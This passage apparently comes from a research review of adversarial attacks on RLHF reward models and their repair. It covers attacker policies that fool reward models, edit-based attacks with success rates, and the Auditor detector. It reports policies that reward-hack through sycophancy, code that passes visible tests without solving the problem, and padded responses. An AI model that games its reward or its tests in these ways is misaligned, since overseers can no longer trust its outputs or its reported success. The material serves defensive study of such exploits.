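With equal weights, the attacker would choose the good response. With $\lambda = 10$, it would choose the bad response that fools neither model if the threshold didn't rule that response out. When Bukharin and colleagues used equal weights, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%, and without the threshold it fell to zero.

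These figures come from a synthetic test in which a large reward model supplied the true scores and the target was a smaller model trained on the large model's labels. An attack succeeded if the target gave an above-average score to a response whose true score was exceptionally low. The success rate was 100% on new prompts. Simply training a policy against the target for too long produced such responses only 1% to 3% of the time.

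Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models. Here an attack succeeded if a judge preferred the response that the reward model scored lower.

| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

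The human evaluation used only 50 samples per method, but it shows that a large reward model with a high benchmark score can still be easy to exploit. It also shows that a language model can be an unreliable judge. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70B model, possibly because some of the exploits also worked on it.

After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack no longer worked, and Bukharin and colleagues stopped. The whole procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

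With human preference data, ordinary policies trained against the repaired reward models stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic setting, the best quality reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is that over-optimisation sets in later. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed (83.3% before the repair and 84.0% after), so the improvement would not have been visible on this test.

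### Detecting exploits with the reward model frozen

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a detector, the Auditor. This small network uses the reward model's internal activations from just before the final score to estimate the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good.

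The Auditor first trains against an adversarial policy called the Hacker. The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus $0.5\log A$, which favors responses that score highly and escape detection. A KL penalty keeps its language plausible.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good, so Beigi and colleagues select likely exploits with the formula

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

Here $G$ is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the dataset's preferred response, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. $C$ compares two directions in the reward model's internal features, one from the rejected response to the Hacker's and the other from the rejected response to the preferred one. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

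Suppose the preferred response scores 3, the rejected response scores 1 and the Hacker's response scores 6. Then $G$ is 1.5. If $C$ is 0.2, $S$ is 1.2 and the Hacker's response is probably an exploit. If $C$ is 0.9, $S$ is only 0.15.

After this contest, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train a new policy with the reward

$$r(y)\,A(y)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. In one test, the Auditor gave genuine responses an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, a response at the first value keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps 4%. The formula needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number raises it. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model is arbitrary, so the choice of scale matters.

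The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and test gaming means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Adv-RM | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's finds | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
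| Response length in tokens | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Test gaming | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Coding problems solved | 37.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor reduced exploitation more than retraining the reward model on the exploits the same Hacker found, and it barely reduced helpfulness. The Auditor had trained against a Hacker that kept adapting to it, whereas the reward model was retrained only once. This is a more likely reason for the difference than the one Beigi and colleagues give, which is that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix while the Auditor acts throughout training. Their explanation overlooks that the Auditor is also frozen by then.

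They consider freezing safe because the Hacker was optimized harder to evade the Auditor than an ordinary policy would be. However, the new policy had a KL penalty half as strong as the Hacker's, so it may reach responses that the Hacker never produced.

The Auditor may also have learned to rely partly on differences in style, which are simpler to detect than exploitation. Like a GAN discriminator, it could do this because its two classes of examples come from different sources: all the good responses come from the preference dataset, and all the exploits come from the Hacker. The high helpfulness score suggests that it did not penalise everything a policy wrote, but a better test would include good responses written by the Hacker.

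### How varied the attacks were

Neither study reports how many different exploits its attacker found. Training an attacker against a fixed target rewards repeating whatever scores best, as does training a GAN's generator against a fixed discriminator.

Adv-RM shows signs of this. About 1,000 adversarial pairs gave the best later policy, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the attack data are "not very diverse". Their examples also show one characteristic weakness for each target. One reward model overrated responses that repeated the prompt, another accepted nonsense in the middle of a long text, and a third overrated text without punctuation. But a few published examples can't show what else each run found.

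Collecting responses throughout training should add some variety, since the attacker may try several exploits before settling on one. Retraining the target also forces the next attacker to look for a different exploit. But repeated retraining could be slow if each round removes only one weakness, much as the collapsed generator on the ring visited one cluster at a time.

Beigi and colleagues' Hacker is under more pressure to keep changing its exploits, because the Auditor learns to recognise them during the same run. They report a "verified exploit yield" of 0.71 for this Hacker, compared with 0.44 for one trained directly on the reduced reward, which tends to steer the Hacker towards genuinely good responses. The yield doesn't measure variety, since a Hacker that repeated a single exploit could score just as well.

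The methods for counting a GAN's modes would help researchers study these attackers. Researchers could group the exploits they discover by type and report how common each type is. They could also train several attackers from different random seeds and check whether all of them find the same weaknesses.

### Whether old exploits still work

Bukharin and colleagues keep the pairs from earlier rounds and train each new reward model from scratch on all of them, which guards against forgetting. They rerun the attack procedure against each new model and report that it succeeds less often, but they do not report whether the first round's exploits fool the second round's model.

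When a policy trained to attack the reward model stops finding errors, the contest has become one-sided. As in a disengaged population, further failed attacks give no information about which weaknesses remain. The reward model may have few errors left, or the attacker may be unable to find them.

Beigi and colleagues store up to 1,000 of the Hacker's past responses and mix them into the Auditor's training. Cutting the limit to 250 raised test gaming from 18.4% to 25.0%, while doubling it to 2,000 made almost no difference (18.1%).

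Beigi and colleagues describe this as a form of fictitious play, but their store does not represent all past opponents equally. It accepts only responses that the Auditor fails to detect and, when full, drops those that the Auditor has learned to recognise. The Auditor could forget an exploit once no example of it remains in the store. Testing the final Auditor on responses from early in the Hacker's training would show whether this happens, but they do not report such a test.

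### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

The later policy training partly tests Adv-RM on new attacks, because an ordinary policy searches for high scores without help from a second reward model. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their repaired models against standard attacks on text classifiers.

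Tamber and colleagues use automatic search instead of a trained adversarial policy. The search starts from a rejected response in the benchmark RewardBench 2, makes up to 512 small edits and succeeds if the result outscores the chosen response to the same prompt. It can edit characters and words at random, swap words using the reward model's gradient, or swap in words that are plausible according to a language model. A separate attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and succeeds if the score rises.

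The repair trains the reward model not to give an edited text a higher score than the original. The table shows how often each attack succeeded after different kinds of training. The combined training also adds small disturbances to the model's numerical representation of words.

| Training against | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
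| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| A combination | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

None of the training used plausible swaps, and an attack using them still succeeded 97% of the time against the best-protected model. It needed more edits, an average of 83 instead of 49 (counting failures as 512). The 97% may be somewhat too high, because dozens of plausible changes could turn a bad response into an acceptable one.

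A short search that finds no successful attack is poor evidence that adversarial training has fixed a model. In a test on a model that ranks search results, the training looked much more effective when the attack could score about 8,000 candidates per text than when it used the full search, which could score about 131,000.

Despite the remaining weaknesses, the combined training helped in RLHF. Policies trained against the repaired reward models drifted less from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence per token. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, compared the resulting Llama-3.1-8B policies on 1,774 prompts. With the weaker of two KL penalties, it chose the policy from the moderately trained repaired model 46.3% of the time and the policy from the ordinary reward model 42.6% of the time. With the stronger penalty, it chose them 46.1% and 39.9% of the time, respectively.

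The lower drift and the judge's preference together suggest that the policies made fewer useless changes. Lower drift alone would not be an improvement, since a policy that learned nothing would not drift at all. But the judge also preferred policies trained with the ordinary reward model to the untrained model, so these runs may have been too short for severe over-optimisation.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) build bad responses word by word, using a language model trained on reversed preferences to propose words and the reward model's score to choose among them. After retraining on these responses, their reward models were on average more robust to padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings, attacks that the retraining had not used.

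Beigi and colleagues tested whether an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit detects another. They measured the probability that it ranks a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine response; random guessing would score 0.5. The Auditor scored 0.75 to 0.77 when the two kinds were sycophancy and excessive length, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when one of them was test gaming.

An Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced test gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. The reduction may have little to do with detection, because an ordinary KL penalty gave almost the same rate, 47.9%, for Llama-2-7B in the main experiments. An Auditor trained on test gaming itself reduced it to 19.6%.

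### Who judged quality

In Adv-RM, the second reward model in effect labels the responses that the attacking policy finds. This saves human work but misses any error that both reward models share. The two models probably shared many errors in the synthetic experiments, because they differed only in the order of their training data. Beigi and colleagues say that such shared errors are why Adv-RM reduced sycophancy less than their Auditor did.

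Human evaluators judged Adv-RM's attacks on the three leading reward models, but not the policies trained after the repair. The judges of those policies included Llama 405B, which had confirmed few of the attacks on the 70B model. Beigi and colleagues report no human evaluation either. They measure sycophancy and problem-solving with known answers and hidden tests, which are harder to exploit than a judge, but they use GPT-4 to identify test gaming. Tamber and colleagues use the labels in RewardBench 2 to determine which response should score higher in an attack, but only Gemini 3 Flash judges their final policies.

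*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses a program as the judge. The attacker changes a correct step in a mathematical solution, and the reward model has to detect the error. The attacker earns 1 point if the reward model accepts the error and nothing if the reward model detects it. The attacker loses a point if the changed step is still correct, so it can't gain by writing good steps.

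The reward model's training examples include errors from past attackers as well as the current one. Language models guided by the trained reward model on mathematics problems scored about 2 to 3 points higher on average than when guided by one trained with ReST-MCTS, an earlier training method. But the program decides whether a step is correct by comparing it with a reference solution, so it may count a valid alternative step as an error and teach the reward model to reject it.
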